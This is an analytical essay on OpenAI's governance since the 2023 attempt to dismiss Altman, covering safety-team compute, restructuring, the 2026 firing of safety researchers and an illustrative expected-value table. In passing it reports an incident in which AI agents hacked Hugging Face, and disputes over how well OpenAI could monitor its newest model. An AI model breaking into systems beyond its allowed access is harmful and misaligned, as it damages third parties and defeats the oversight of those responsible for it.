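In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI gave its superalignment team four years to solve its problem and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. Because the promise didn't cover future computing power, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, even if the company had kept its word. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had at times been "struggling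 for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team within days of his and Sutskever's departures and moved its members to other groups. In October 2024 it also closed the team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI.

The failed dismissal did some of this damage. By most accounts Sutskever hardly worked at OpenAI after that November, so the team lost its most senior advocate just as it was competing with product teams for chips. If the dismissal had held and most of the staff had stayed, he would have been asking for those chips from a board that had just acted on his advice. He would probably have got more of them, but perhaps not all, because a chief executive who could not ship products could not have paid for them.

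OpenAI's structure changed next. Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024 that Altman had told staff the company would become a more traditional for-profit. OpenAI was then working on a $6.5 billion funding round at a valuation of $150 billion. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors. Investors' returns are no longer capped. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and a committee led by Kolter can stop a release.

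That is a mixed result, and state officials deserve some credit for the better half. They had power over the company that the old directors lacked, because employees could not threaten them by resigning. A board that had won in 2023 would have been better placed to keep the profit caps, but it would have had to pay the same computing bills and might have ended up making much the same deal on better terms.

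In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. He said the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.

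In a joint letter on 8 October, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest model. They warned that the company might use their dismissal to restrict outside auditors, and that such abrupt firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies, and called this a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Denver 7's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company described a "breach of trust" and that the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

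Readers of this dispute are in the same position as OpenAI's staff in November 2023. An organisation has removed people for breaking its trust and has published no examples. Anyone who thinks the old directors may have had good reasons that they failed to explain should accept that OpenAI may have them too. The company may also be protecting somebody's privacy. Still, whatever the reasons, the dismissals are likely to discourage the remaining staff from talking to auditors, who need their help because the laboratory is hard to inspect from outside.

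Some evidence points the other way. On 11 September 2026 Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year, because with "everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment". Ma reported that Altman was happy to delay so that OpenAI could do what safety required. Altman also defended the arrangement under which the board had dismissed him, saying the company had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this, when it needed to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

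OpenAI's chief executive gave up little with this concession, though, however noble the reason he gave for it. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay for reasons unrelated to safety. SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply soon after its own huge listing, and markets were unsettled.

Altman's remarks about slowing down are better evidence, because he took a legal risk by making them. He told staff that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, and he suggested to Fortune that the leading companies might be close to a pact on the pace of development. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google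 made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that four consumers sued about a week later, claiming that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, so it shows that such remarks carried legal risk, but it does not prove that a pact exists.

Other laboratories face the same pressure. Ma noted that in the same week an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. If a laboratory founded by people who left OpenAI over safety draws the same complaint, then replacing Altman would have changed less than either side supposes. Another chief executive would have had the same competitors, need for money and temptation to release a model early, though the board and the safety staff might have known more about these pressures.

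### How the answer depends on Microsoft

These invented numbers illustrate how much the expected effect on safety depends on the chance that the staff would move to Microsoft as a group. Altman's return, the outcome that happened, scores zero for safety, and each alternative scores above or below it. The middle column shows how a director might have guessed, on Thursday 16 November, that the remaining chances would divide if the staff did not move as a group.

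| Outcome | Share of cases without a mass move to Microsoft | Points for safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI continues with most of its staff | 65% | +15 |
| Merger with Anthropic | 5% | +5 |
| OpenAI shrinks and its people scatter | 30% | −5 |
| Staff move to Microsoft under Altman | | −15 |

Without a mass move, the average is 0.65 × 15 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.30 × 5, or 8.5 points. If the chance of the move is *p*, the expected result is 8.5 × (1 − *p*) − 15 × *p*, or 8.5 − 23.5 × *p*.

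| Chance of a mass move to Microsoft | Expected points, compared with Altman's return |
|---|---|
| 10% | +6.2 |
| 20% | +3.8 |
| 36% | 0 |
| 50% | −3.3 |
| 70% | −8.0 |

A dismissal that held would have been better for safety than Altman's return only if the chance of staff moving to Microsoft was below about 36 per cent. On the Thursday before the dismissal, 10 or 20 per cent would have been a fair guess. Nobody had made an offer, although a careful director would have noticed that Microsoft had the computers, the licence and the money to make one. By Monday evening, when the offer was public and most of the staff were threatening to accept it, 70 per cent was a better estimate.

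After Monday's letter, with so many signatures, OpenAI would have been unlikely to keep most of its staff even if Microsoft had withdrawn its offer. Suppose that, without a mass move to Microsoft, the chances had become 20 per cent for an intact OpenAI, 5 per cent for a merger and 75 per cent for a dispersal. The average then falls from 8.5 points to −0.5, and holding out loses whatever Microsoft does. On these numbers, the same director could reasonably have wanted the dismissal to hold on Thursday and voted to end it on Tuesday.

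These scores are open to dispute, and the score for the move to Microsoft matters most. Someone who thinks a large, heavily regulated company would have been nearly as careful as OpenAI might score the move at −5. Refusing to reinstate Altman would then be the better choice until the chance of the move reached 63 per cent. Someone who judges the record since 2023 more harshly might raise every alternative by 5 points, which would put the threshold at about 57 per cent. If the chance of the move was 70 per cent, refusing on the Tuesday was still the worse choice under either scoring.

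The calculation also leaves out what was lost when the attempt failed. It compares a dismissal that held with one that failed, but on the Thursday the directors were choosing between trying and not trying. If they had not tried, Sutskever would still have been at work, Toner and McCauley would still have had their votes, and the superalignment team would have had both its leaders. A failed attempt therefore also harmed safety, and the likelier failure was, the better the prospects after a successful dismissal had to be to justify trying.
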